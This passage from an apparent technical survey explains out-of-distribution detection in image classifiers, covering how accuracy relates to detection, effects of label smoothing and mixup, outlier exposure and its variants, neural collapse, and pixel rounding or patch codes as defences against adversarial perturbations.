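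The score with the higher AUROC can also have the lower OSCR. For one network with 64.3% accuracy, switching from the softmax probability to the maximum logit raised AUROC from 68.9% to 69.6% but lowered OSCR from 51.4% to 50.7%. The maximum logit was slightly better at separating familiar from unfamiliar photos, but apparently it also rejected more familiar photos that the classifier had labelled correctly.

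### Whether more accurate classifiers detect better

Vaze and colleagues found strong evidence that more accurate classifiers are also better at detecting unfamiliar inputs. If this holds, ordinary progress in image recognition would improve both without a trade-off. They trained small networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs, with six classes for training and four held out in CIFAR-10, and 20 for training and 180 held out in TinyImageNet. Across five such benchmarks and three training methods, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

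Differences between the datasets probably account for much of that figure. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and an unfamiliar digit is easy to spot, while both tasks are hard on TinyImageNet. The correlation would be high even if the more accurate networks within each dataset were no better at detection.

Vaze and colleagues also compared many kinds of network on ImageNet, with two sets of 1,000 unfamiliar classes. The correlation was 0.88 for classes similar to the training classes and 0.63 for less similar ones. Among five ResNets of different depths, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00. The ResNet result is hard to attribute to the data, but deeper networks differ in capacity as well as accuracy, and five models is a small sample.

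Their best evidence comes from improving the training of one small network step by step on TinyImageNet, using the maximum logit as the score.

| Training, with each change added to the last | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 passes through the data | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 passes and a better learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger data augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 passes | 82.5% | 78.2% |
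| A gradual start to the learning rate | 82.5% | 78.4% |
| Label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

No step made either measure worse. The published AUROC for the softmax baseline on this dataset was only 57.7%, largely because earlier researchers had trained the network for 30 passes through the training data. Some of the apparent progress in specialised detection methods therefore came from comparing them with a poorly trained classifier. When Vaze and colleagues gave one of the best specialised methods the same improved training, its average AUROC over six benchmarks was within 0.03 points of the maximum logit's.

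They suggest an explanation based on the size of the features. The usual training loss falls when the network produces large logits for photos it can classify confidently. A large logit for the wrong class raises the loss sharply, so keeping the features small gives a lower loss on photos that are hard to classify. Photos from unfamiliar classes will often be hard to classify too, and so get small features. In a simplified network with only two features, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 95.4% during training, and AUROC rose from 79.7% to 91.3%.

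Pretraining on large datasets seemed to offer even bigger gains. In 2020, Hendrycks and other colleagues found in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* that pretrained language models handled shifted text better than older models did and were also better at detecting unfamiliar text. A year later, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan used a pretrained vision transformer to distinguish unfamiliar images from CIFAR-10 from familiar ones in CIFAR-100, a hard pair of datasets to separate. They raised AUROC from the previous best of about 85% to about 96%.

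Such results are hard to interpret because the pretraining data may include the supposedly unfamiliar classes. The vision transformer that Vaze and colleagues tested did better than the trend for other networks, but its pretraining had covered categories from both of the sets they treated as unfamiliar. A network that has learned about trucks should separate them from animals more easily. This helps if users will mostly encounter things that the pretraining covered, but it is weak evidence that the network can detect something new to it. On the sorting-machine images, which are far from typical pretraining data, Krumpl and colleagues found no clear advantage for larger designs, including vision transformers.

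### Fifty-six versions of one network

*One Model, Many Behaviors* compares 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different methods. Because the networks share one architecture, the effects of size and design can't be confused with the effect of accuracy, as they can in comparisons between architectures. The researchers ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, using eight test sets that ranged from classes resembling those in ImageNet to handwritten digits and artificial images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

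They measured the relationship with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if one has no tendency to rise or fall with the other. Among networks with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50's 76.19%, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38. It was −0.082 among the more accurate networks and 0.04 across all the networks. The results for FPR95 were similar.

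The table shows some of the networks, with AUROC averaged over all the detectors and test sets.

| Training method | Accuracy | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, largest ℓ∞ budget | 54.6% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 budget of 3 | 62.9% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial training with a budget of zero | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| Mixup | 77.6% | 84.1% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 89.7% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 79.7% |
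| timm A1 recipe | 80.1% | 84.7% |
| TorchVision 2 recipe | 80.9% | 74.3% |

Most of the networks below the original accuracy had undergone adversarial training, so the rising part of the trend mainly reflects that method. The third row is ordinary training, because a budget of zero allows no attack. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training with the largest budget lowered accuracy by 21 points and AUROC by 18, so the networks also became worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. Very small budgets hardly changed either measure.

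Above 76.19% accuracy, detection falls only slightly on average, but the results vary widely between methods. Mixup and AugMix gave almost the same accuracy, yet their mean AUROCs differ by 5.6 points. Both methods alter the training photos, but AugMix keeps each photo's original label, while mixup blends the labels of two photos. AugMix is one of several methods that improved both accuracy and detection over ordinary training. The most accurate network in the study, trained with the TorchVision 2 recipe, was one of the worst detectors.

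The detector matters too. At accuracies above the original, AUROC fell sharply for ReAct and the related method SCALE, but hardly at all for GRAM. The type of unfamiliar input explained the largest share of the variation in AUROC, at 34%, followed by the particular pairing of network and detector at 21%, the network alone at 10%, and the detector alone at 7%.

These results can be reconciled with those of Vaze and colleagues, who mostly raised accuracy by training a weak network properly or by using a deeper one. Many of the gains in the 56-network study came from applying newer recipes to a network that was already well trained, and some of those recipes change the logits in a way that harms detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* also tested four vision transformers, which were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detection, so the problem is probably not specific to ResNet-50.

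### How label smoothing and mixup reduce the scores

TorchVision 2 is the newer training recipe from torchvision, a popular software library that offers trained networks. In *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Xiong, Xu and Yao investigated why the library's newer networks are more accurate than its older ones but worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. They trained a smaller network on 200 ImageNet classes several times, adding one part of the new recipe each time. Longer training, averaging the weights over time, blanking out parts of photos and random changes to colour or shape made little difference to detection. Label smoothing and mixup caused most of the decline in detection.

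Label smoothing and mixup both change the training labels. In ordinary training, the label for a cat photo gives cat a probability of 1 and every other class 0. Label smoothing moves a little of this probability to the other classes. With ten classes and the usual strength of 0.1, cat gets 0.91 and each other class gets 0.01. Mixup blends two photos and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70% cat photo and 30% dog photo has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog.

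The effect on the logits follows from the training rule. Each update changes the cat logit in proportion to

(probability of cat in the label) − (probability of cat according to the network)

When a network trains on a photo of a cat, the update to the cat logit is proportional to the label's value for cat minus p, the probability the network gives cat. With an ordinary label, this difference is 1 − p, which stays positive however confident the network becomes, so the cat logit keeps growing. With label smoothing, it is 0.91 − p, so the update lowers the logit if p is 0.97. Mixup has a similar effect on blended photos. Xiong and colleagues proved that, for a single training step, both methods increase the largest logit by no more than ordinary training does.

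Smaller logits do not necessarily harm detection. Suppose a familiar photo has a maximum logit of 10 and an unfamiliar one has 8. If both fall by 30%, to 7 and 5.6, the familiar photo still scores higher. But if the familiar photo's logit falls by 40% and the unfamiliar one's by 20%, they become 6 and 6.4, and the unfamiliar photo scores higher. Xiong and colleagues proved that, under simple assumptions, AUROC cannot rise when the maximum logit falls by a larger percentage for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. In their experiments, both label smoothing and mixup reduced the maximum logit more for familiar photos. With mixup alone, accuracy on the 200 classes rose from 86.4% to 86.9%, but AUROC fell from 87.0% to 84.0%.

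If the damage is mainly in the logits, refitting the last layer should repair much of it. Xiong and colleagues tested this on the library's ResNet-50 by retraining only the last layer, without label smoothing or mixup.

| ResNet-50 | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, distance to training features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old recipe | 76.2% | 83.0% | 80.6% |
| New recipe | 80.9% | 72.8% | 79.9% |
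| New recipe, last layer refitted | 80.3% | 83.1% | 79.9% |

Refitting restored the AUROC of the maximum logit but lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, leaving the network 4.1 points more accurate than the old one. Detection did not recover fully, because at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar photos, the refitted network accepted 63.1% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 53.0% for the old network. Refitting also changes the weights, so it goes slightly beyond post-hoc detection, towards methods that retrain the classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs.

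The last column also shows why the new recipe barely affects some detectors. The distance score never uses the logits, so it lost only 0.7 points under the new recipe, and refitting the last layer could not change it. Its advantage is mainly stability, since it performed worse than the maximum logit under the old recipe.

The newer recipes change the features, which affects some detectors more than others. *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that mixup, CutMix and the TorchVision 2 recipe made the features smaller and less varied. ReAct depends on a pattern of large features typical of ordinary training, while GRAM and the distance score depend less on how large individual features are. When the unfamiliar inputs were photos of plants from a nature dataset, ReAct wrongly accepted only 16.8% of them with the original network, compared with 30.6% for the maximum logit. With the TorchVision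 2 network, ReAct did worse than the maximum logit, accepting 88.6% compared with 77.5%.

Researchers usually develop and test new detectors on networks with ordinary training, and several detectors in the study performed best or nearly best on the original ResNet-50. A detector's high rank on a benchmark that uses one such network may therefore be a poor guide to how well it will work with a newer network.

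Label smoothing does not always harm detection. In the TinyImageNet experiment of Vaze and colleagues, it raised AUROC from 78.4% to 83.0%, also with the maximum logit. This result might depend on the network being small, on its having only 20 training classes, or on the unfamiliar classes coming from the same dataset. It is consistent with the proof by Xiong and colleagues, in which label smoothing harms detection only if the logits of familiar inputs shrink proportionally more than those of unfamiliar ones. Nobody has yet shown how to tell in advance when that will happen. Vaze and colleagues used no label smoothing on their other five benchmarks, because they chose the strength that gave the highest accuracy, and there it was zero.

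### Telling unfamiliar inputs from errors

Some researchers suspect that detectors only find inputs on which the classifier is unsure. If so, a detector would separate unfamiliar photos from familiar ones that the classifier gets right, but not from familiar ones that it gets wrong. A more accurate classifier would then appear to be a better detector simply because it makes fewer errors.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Let a be the classifier's accuracy. A random familiar photo is one that the classifier gets right with probability a, so

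AUROC = a × (AUROC for correctly classified photos) + (1 − a) × (AUROC for misclassified photos)

*One Model, Many Behaviors* gives both parts for three detectors, along with the AUROC for telling correctly classified photos from misclassified ones.

| Detector | Correct against unfamiliar | Misclassified against unfamiliar | Correct against misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 90.7% | 67.7% | 84.8% |
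| Distance to training features | 89.1% | 84.0% | 63.2% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

The softmax probability is much worse at separating unfamiliar photos from familiar ones when the classifier gets the familiar ones wrong. GRAM separates them equally well whether or not the classifier gets the familiar ones right. With the original ResNet-50, all 21 detectors did better than chance even on misclassified photos.

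If the first two columns stayed fixed, each extra point of accuracy would raise the AUROC of the softmax probability by 0.23 points and leave that of GRAM unchanged. The gap between the two columns averages about 10 points across all the detectors, so the 21-point loss of accuracy under the strongest adversarial training would lower AUROC by only about 2 points. AUROC actually fell by 18 points, so most of the fall must have another cause. Adversarial training also reduces the margins between logits, which would make detection harder even on photos that the classifier gets right.

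The last column helps to estimate how many correct answers are lost when a detector rejects familiar photos. GRAM's scores do not separate the classifier's errors from its correct answers, so it should reject both at nearly the same rate, and a classifier with 76.19% accuracy would be left with about 72.4% of familiar photos accepted and correct. For the other two detectors, we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the scores of correctly classified and misclassified photos follow bell curves of equal width. This gives about 73.4% for the distance score and 75.5% for the softmax probability. The softmax figure is higher because most of the familiar photos it rejects are ones the classifier would have got wrong.

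The best choice therefore depends on what the user wants to reject. A doctor might want to review every scan that the classifier is likely to get wrong, whether or not it shows an unfamiliar disease, so a score that also catches errors would help. In a food-sorting machine, an almond that the classifier assigns to the wrong variety is still food, and rejecting it would be a waste. A detector such as GRAM, which ignores the classifier's errors, may be more useful there.

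## Training a classifier to detect unfamiliar inputs

Post-hoc detectors depend on the features that ordinary training produces. A network can instead be trained to respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, but this changes the weights it uses to classify, so it can lower accuracy.

### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced the best-known method. Outlier exposure trains a network on its usual labelled photos together with a large set of outliers, which are photos that belong to none of its classes. It minimises

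E[ −log p_y(x) ] + λ · E[ −(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′) ]

where x is a familiar photo with correct class y, x′ is an outlier, K is the number of classes and pₖ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. With ten classes, a truck photo that gets 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for every other class has an outlier loss of 4.15. If it gets 0.1 for every class, the loss is 2.30, the lowest possible.

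Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text so that the effect on accuracy would be negligible. They usually fine-tuned a trained image network for ten more passes through the data. This raised the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100.

The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers, so the networks had learned something fairly general. For example, a house-number classifier trained with natural photos as outliers got better at detecting emojis. But outlier exposure barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 photos, raising its AUROC from 75.4% to 75.7%. The outliers also need to be realistic and varied. When Hendrycks and colleagues used noisy copies of the training photos, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

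A more direct design adds an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on photos of plant diseases, treats this design as a rough upper bound on performance when the designers know the outliers in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues tested on unknown outliers and found it less effective than training the classifier to make uniform predictions on outliers.

Both terms of the loss train the same features. If a network uses fur as evidence for "cat" and the outliers include foxes, the second term weakens that link. This could raise accuracy if the network learns to use features that only cats have, but it could lower it on blurry photos where fur is the only clear evidence.

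Training with outliers has both raised and lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. Hendrycks and colleagues' ordinary network had 94.84% accuracy, the one fine-tuned with outliers had 94.73%, and the one trained with outliers from the start had 95.74% and was also the best at detection. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) used the same source of outliers with a larger network. Training with outliers from the start lowered that network's accuracy from 95.11% to 94.88%. The difference is only 23 photos out of 10,000 and could be chance, but it suggests that the earlier gain of 0.9 points is not typical.

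### Fourteen training methods compared

The *OpenOOD v1.5* benchmark of Zhang and colleagues reports both accuracy and outlier detection performance for many training methods. It separates near outliers, such as CIFAR-100 photos shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier, from far ones, such as photos of house numbers. Each cell in the next table gives accuracy, then AUROC for near outliers. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

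| Training method | Uses outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with maximum softmax probability | No | 95.06%, 88.03% | 77.25%, 80.27% | 86.37%, 83.34% |
| RotPred (also predicts how far a photo has been rotated) | No | 95.35%, 92.68% | 76.03%, 76.43% | 86.37%, 81.59% |
| VOS (invents outliers among the network's features) | No | 94.31%, 87.70% | 77.20%, 80.93% | 86.23%, 82.51% |
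| Outlier exposure | Yes | 94.63%, 94.82% | 76.84%, 88.30% | 85.82%, 84.84% |
| MCD (trains two classifiers to disagree on outliers) | Yes | 94.95%, 91.03% | 75.83%, 77.07% | 86.12%, 83.62% |
| UDG (sorts outliers into clusters during training) | Yes | 92.36%, 89.91% | 71.54%, 78.02% | 68.11%, 74.30% |

On all three datasets, outlier exposure lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point and improved detection of near outliers. On ImageNet-200, though, its AUROC for far outliers fell from 90.13% to 89.02%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on outliers helps mainly when they resemble the test outliers, as they did for near outliers on CIFAR-100.

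On CIFAR-100, seven of the 12 methods with accuracy figures lost more than one percentage point of accuracy, and one of them, CSI, lost more than 15. Zhang and colleagues understate these losses when they describe the loss for most methods as slight, within 1%.

RotPred was the only method that beat ordinary training with the softmax detector on accuracy and on both kinds of detection. It did so on two of the four benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and the full ImageNet, but neither result is strong evidence that detection training raises accuracy. The accuracy gain on CIFAR-10 was 0.29 points, smaller than the standard deviation of 0.52 across RotPred's three runs. The gain on ImageNet was 0.37 points, but Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the networks for this benchmark for 30 extra passes unless a method's designers had already released a trained one, and the ordinary network had no extra training.

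The results also depend on the detector. On the ordinary ImageNet network, ASH, a post-hoc detector that discards most of a photo's feature values, had AUROCs of 78.2% for near outliers and 95.7% for far ones. RotPred had 76.5% and 90.0%. When ordinary training is paired with the best available detector, RotPred therefore outperforms it on both measures only on CIFAR-10.

AugMix did better on ImageNet than any of these specialised methods, although it is a data augmentation method that wasn't designed for detection. It raised accuracy, and it also raised ASH's AUROC to 82.2% for near outliers and 96.1% for far ones. AugMix also did well in the study of 56 ResNets.

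Whether a method improves accuracy can depend on the baseline. *Rank-1 Weight-Corrected Trainable Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) corrects a method that averages several versions of a network's weights. With outlier exposure on CIFAR-100, the correction raised the averaged network's accuracy from 69.94% to 72.69% and the energy score's AUROC for detecting images of house numbers from 85.4% to 90.1%. However, plain fine-tuning with outlier exposure gave a higher accuracy of 73.94%.

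### Three ways that outliers can interfere

Wu, Jiang and colleagues give three reasons why training on outliers might lower accuracy, the first of which they call contradictory gradients. On a familiar photo, ordinary training raises only the logit of the correct class. On an outlier, training towards uniform predictions raises the logit of every class whose probability is below 1/K. For the truck photo with 0.91 for cat and 0.01 for each other class, outlier exposure lowers the cat logit but raises the other nine, although the truck belongs to none of those classes either. An alternative loss based on the energy score lowers every logit on outliers and, to balance this, raises every logit on familiar photos, including the dog logit on a photo of a cat.

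It isn't obvious that this must be harmful. Label smoothing can also raise the logits of wrong classes, and it often improves accuracy.

The second problem, false likelihood, is that a high logit doesn't mean an input is typical of a class. Suppose a network has one feature, z, with a mean of 2 for cats and −2 for dogs and a standard deviation of 1 in both classes. The logits that best separate them are 2z − 2 for cat and −2z − 2 for dog. An ordinary cat with z = 1.5 has a cat logit of 1. A truck with z = 6 has a cat logit of 10, even though it is four standard deviations from the average cat. The logit measures how far an input lies on the cat side of the boundary, so it keeps growing as z rises above 2 and the input becomes less like a cat.

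The same example illustrates the third problem, distribution shift. Outlier exposure trains the network to make the truck's two logits equal, which happens at z = 0. The truck's feature starts at z = 6, so it has to pass through the cats' features around z = 2 to get there. While they overlap, the network gets opposite training signals for nearly identical features.

ICE, the method that Wu, Jiang and colleagues propose, replaces each logit with the negative squared distance to a learned class centre, adjusted for how the features vary:

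hᵢ(z) = −(z − mᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is the centre of class i and Σ is a learned covariance matrix that all classes share. In the example, the truck's score for cat is −16 and the ordinary cat's is −0.25, so the cat now scores higher. Training pulls familiar photos towards their own class's centre and pushes outliers away from the nearest centre. If the truck moves, it moves outwards, so it never passes through the cats.

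These are the results for networks trained from scratch, with AUROC averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with maximum softmax probability | 95.11% | 90.82% | 76.01% | 75.56% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.88% | 98.97% | 75.82% | 90.47% |
| Energy loss | 94.13% | 99.10% | 75.75% | 90.73% |
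| ICE | 96.38% | 99.16% | 77.74% | 90.91% |

ICE improved both accuracy and detection over ordinary training on both datasets, and its accuracy gains were larger than RotPred's. It was only slightly better than outlier exposure at detection, and on CIFAR-100 its FPR95 was worse, at 34.95% compared with 31.84%. ICE also trained on extra photos that the ordinary network never saw, which may explain part of its accuracy gain. The photos alone can't be enough to raise accuracy, because outlier exposure used the same ones and lost accuracy.

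The three explanations have less support than the method itself. Changing only the last layer, which addresses false likelihood, lowered the energy method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.13% to 93.95%. Using a loss that scores each class separately, which avoids contradictory gradients, raised it to 95.81%. That is about three-quarters of the gain from the energy method to ICE, so contradictory gradients may be the most important of the three. But a version of ICE that doesn't pull familiar photos towards their class centres, which should also avoid contradictory gradients, had only 90.44% accuracy and an AUROC of 74.03%. The pull seems to matter a great deal, whether or not distribution shift is the reason.

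### Unfamiliar classes and noisy photos

Outlier exposure can make a network much worse at labelling noisy photos while barely changing its accuracy on clean ones. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network this way. Its accuracy fell from 87.35% to 72.57% on photos with added random noise, but only from 96.11% to 96.04% on clean photos. Li and colleagues found a similar problem with a ResNet-18, whose accuracy on shifted data fell by over 10% across their benchmarks.

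Part of the accuracy drop on CIFAR-10 could come from the choice of outliers. Zhang, Feng and colleagues used shrunken photos from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include cats and dogs, so the network was trained to be unsure about many photos of its own classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* removed 203 ImageNet categories related to CIFAR from its training outliers. With that cleaner set, accuracy on noisy photos still fell, to 80.51%, but the drop was about half as large. On CIFAR-100, the cleaner set made little difference, and outlier exposure still lowered accuracy on noisy photos by about 10 points.

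The weight of the outlier loss affects both the detection of unfamiliar photos and accuracy on noisy ones. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, a thousandth of the usual weight reduced the share of unfamiliar photos that the network accepted from 35.2% to 8.4%, while the error rate on noisy photos rose from 9.6% to 13.6%. The usual weight reduced the share accepted only a little further, to 5.6%, but raised the error rate to 18.5%. Since the smaller weight gave most of the benefit, a user who cares about noisy photos should probably choose a weight much lower than usual.

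Zhang, Feng and colleagues argue that this conflict follows from the goal of outlier exposure. A low outlier loss means nearly uniform predictions on unfamiliar photos. If the network can't treat unfamiliar photos and noisy photos of known classes very differently, its predictions on the noisy ones will be nearly uniform too, which gives them a high loss. Their theorem puts this as

loss on noisy photos ≥ C − √2 · E[ √(outlier loss − log K) ] − 2d

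where d measures how differently the available networks can behave on the two kinds of photo, and C is a constant.

The theorem puts a lower bound on the loss, but a network can have a high loss and still be accurate. If it gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 and each of nine others about 0.099, its prediction is correct despite very low confidence. The bound is also weak. With ten classes and unambiguous labels, the proof gives C a value of at most 0.8. Even if the outlier loss is at its minimum and d is zero, the theorem guarantees only a loss of at least 0.8. A network could have that loss by giving the correct class a probability of 45% on every photo, which can be enough to label them all correctly. If d is 0.4 or more, the theorem guarantees nothing, and d could easily be that large for a flexible network that can distinguish a noisy image of a cat from an image of a house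 number. The argument makes the conflict plausible but doesn't show that it is unavoidable.

Their remedy, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), separates how unfamiliar an input is from how unsure the network is about its class. The network produces a positive number αₖ for each class, and the probability of class k is αₖ divided by the total. Values of 90 for cat and 10 for dog give the same probabilities as 9 and 1, but the larger total indicates that the input is more like the training data. Roughly speaking, DUL fine-tunes the network to lower the total for outliers, with a penalty that keeps their class probabilities close to what they were before. If the network gave a truck a 90% probability of being a cat, that probability stays at about 90%, but the low total marks the truck as unfamiliar.

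Each cell in the next table gives accuracy on clean photos, accuracy on noisy photos and AUROC. The CIFAR networks used the unfiltered ImageNet outliers.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure | DUL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.11%, 87.35%, 89.28% | 96.04%, 72.57%, 98.72% | 96.02%, 88.01%, 98.47% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.99%, 55.95%, 80.19% | 80.21%, 45.48%, 95.33% | 81.30%, 56.27%, 95.24% |
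| ImageNet-200 | 85.15%, 74.84%, 86.98% | 84.92%, 74.75%, 89.05% | 85.65%, 75.59%, 89.27% |

DUL kept nearly all of the gain in detection without losing accuracy on noisy photos. Its average error rate on CIFAR-10 across 15 types of corruption, such as blur and fog, was also close to that of ordinary training (23.7% compared with 23.6%), while outlier exposure had an error rate of 32.4%.

On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure hardly reduced accuracy on noisy photos, and it was slightly more accurate than ordinary training across the 15 corruptions. The ImageNet outliers came from classes outside the 200, so the network was never trained to give uncertain predictions for its own classes. Outlier exposure also improved detection by only two points. The large conflict on the CIFAR datasets may therefore be a poor guide to results on larger photos.

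On CIFAR-10, Zhang, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned with DUL at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one for outlier exposure, so DUL could do less damage simply because it changes the network less. But they also added DUL's penalty to the two older methods. With the energy loss, accuracy on noisy photos rose from 79.0% to 87.5%, and the share of unfamiliar photos accepted rose only from 3.6% to 6.2%. With outlier exposure, accuracy on noisy photos rose from 72.6% to 87.4%, but the share accepted rose from 6.6% to 29.6%. This is good evidence for their explanation that uniform predictions directly conflict with keeping the class probabilities unchanged, while a high energy score does not.

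*AOE* (2026) keeps the outlier loss but replaces the uniform label with a softened version of the network's own prediction. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1, so the truck photo's label would be 0.51 for cat and 0.05 for each other class. *AOE* proves that a suitable temperature shrinks the differences between class scores less than a uniform label does. This gentler target might also hurt the network's performance on noisy photos less, but the proof concerns how well the detector separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs.

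### Tight clusters

Detection can also conflict with learning new classes later. As a network trains, its features for photos of the same class tend to gather around a single point, and the class centres become equally spaced. Researchers call this neural collapse. If all cat photos produce almost the same features, a fox photo is easy to notice even when its features are only slightly different. But the cat features then contain little information about how one cat differs from another, so they are a poor basis for learning to recognise breeds.

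Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared how well different layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes supported detection and transfer. They tested detection with the energy score, and transfer by training a small classifier on each layer's features to recognise new classes. Layers with tighter clusters were better for detection (a correlation of 0.77) and worse for transfer (−0.60). Later layers usually have tighter clusters, so depth could explain some of this.

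Harun and colleagues therefore use different layers for the two tasks. In the main part of the network, they add a penalty that grows when a photo's features get too close to those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. They follow this part with a small network, called a projector, whose fixed weights encourage tight and evenly spaced clusters. They use the features from before the projector for transfer, and the whole network for detection and ordinary classification. They report that this works well for detection and transfer across several datasets and network designs.

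*BootOOD* (2025) uses neural collapse to avoid using real outliers. It builds artificial ones from the features of familiar photos, partly because training the main classifier to handle many kinds of real outlier can lower its accuracy.

Tighter clusters don't always make detection easier, though. Harun and colleagues cite evidence that label smoothing strengthens neural collapse, but it made detection worse in experiments by Xiong and colleagues. This may be because label smoothing changes the size of the logits.

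## Changing how images are encoded

Some methods change how the input photo is encoded rather than how the network trains. For example, they round the pixel values or replace each patch of the photo with a code.

No encoding can raise the highest accuracy possible in principle. A lossless encoding leaves it unchanged, because a classifier can recover the original photo and apply the best rule for pixels. If the encoding is lossy, any rule for the codes is also a rule for pixels (encode the photo, then apply the rule), so the best accuracy on the codes cannot exceed the best accuracy on pixels. The same reasoning applies to adversarial accuracy, provided the attacker alters the photo before it is encoded.

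Real networks learn from finite data and fall short of the best possible rule, so an encoding that adds no information can still help by making a good rule easier to learn. Suppose one class lies inside a circle and the other outside it. A linear classifier can't separate them using each point's horizontal and vertical position. Distance from the centre and angle carry the same information, but with these inputs the classifier needs only a single threshold on the distance.

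A lossy encoding helps if it discards variation unrelated to the label. Converting photos to greyscale means a network doesn't have to learn from a limited number of examples that ginger cats and black cats are both cats. The same conversion would hurt a network that sorts ripe tomatoes from unripe ones, because it removes the colour that distinguishes them.

### Rounding pixel values

Rounding pixel values removes small changes, which rarely matter to the label, but only if the changed value still rounds to the same number. Suppose every value from 0 to 255 is rounded to the nearest multiple of 32, and an attacker can change each value by up to 8, the usual budget of 8/255. A value of 66 is safe, because everything from 58 to 74 rounds to 64. A value of 75 also rounds to 64, but the attacker can raise it to 83, which rounds to 96.

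An attacker who can shift each value by up to ε = 8 steps can change the code of any value within 8 steps of a rounding boundary, on either side. If the boundaries are 32 steps apart and the values are evenly spread, half of the values are that close (2ε/32 = 16/32). Random noise of up to 8 steps would change only one code in eight, and those changes would go in both directions and largely cancel out.

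Rounding may not weaken the attacker. If the attacker tries to raise every value, only the quarter just below a rounding boundary will move up, but each will move by 32 steps. The average increase is 8 steps, the same as without rounding, so a linear classifier that adds up the pixels would be just as easy to fool.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, measured how rounding pixel values affects trained networks. Rounding has no useful gradient for an attack to follow, so they used a smooth approximation of it to choose each step of the attack. The results below are for standard networks, retrained on rounded photos in the cases that used rounding.

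| Dataset and budget | Levels per value | Accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 256 (no rounding) | 99.17% | 0.00% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 2 | 99.09% | 80.91% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 16 | 94.22% | 13.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 8 | 92.27% | 28.13% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2 | 80.38% | 46.44% |

On handwritten digits, rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 makes a classifier much more robust with almost no loss of accuracy. Most pixels in these images are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 cannot move them past the rounding threshold of 0.5.

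CIFAR-10 photos have no such gaps between their pixel values. With eight levels, about 36 steps apart, an attacker with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size, can change only about 11% of the codes if the values are evenly spread. This attack still reduced accuracy from 92% to 28%.

Chen and colleagues also tried choosing the codes to suit the data, for instance by using the most common colours in the training photos. With 300 colours, a retrained CIFAR-10 network had 94.4% accuracy but only 20.5% adversarial accuracy. They explain that only very simple images allow both accuracy and robustness, because accuracy requires many codes, so that each pixel has a close match, while robustness requires codes that are far apart with few pixels in between.

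### Codes for whole patches

A code can also stand for a whole patch of a photo. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested this with vision transformers in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*. For each patch of 16 by 16 pixels, an ordinary vision transformer multiplies the 768 colour values by a table of learned weights to produce a list of numbers called a pixel embedding.

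Mao and colleagues add a second description of each patch. An encoder, which is a separate convolutional network, turns the patch into a list of 256 numbers. The program compares this list with the 1,024 entries of a learned codebook and picks the nearest:

code = the j that minimises ‖e(x) − Vⱼ‖₂

where e(x) is the encoder's output and Vⱼ is entry j. It then throws away the encoder's output and keeps only the codebook entry, so two patches with the same code become identical. Choosing one entry out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, while the original patch takes 6,144.

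The simplest way of joining the two descriptions worked best overall. The program places the 256 numbers from the codebook next to a short pixel embedding of 32 numbers and fills the remaining places with zeros. The rest of the transformer is unchanged. A "codes only" version omits the pixel embedding.

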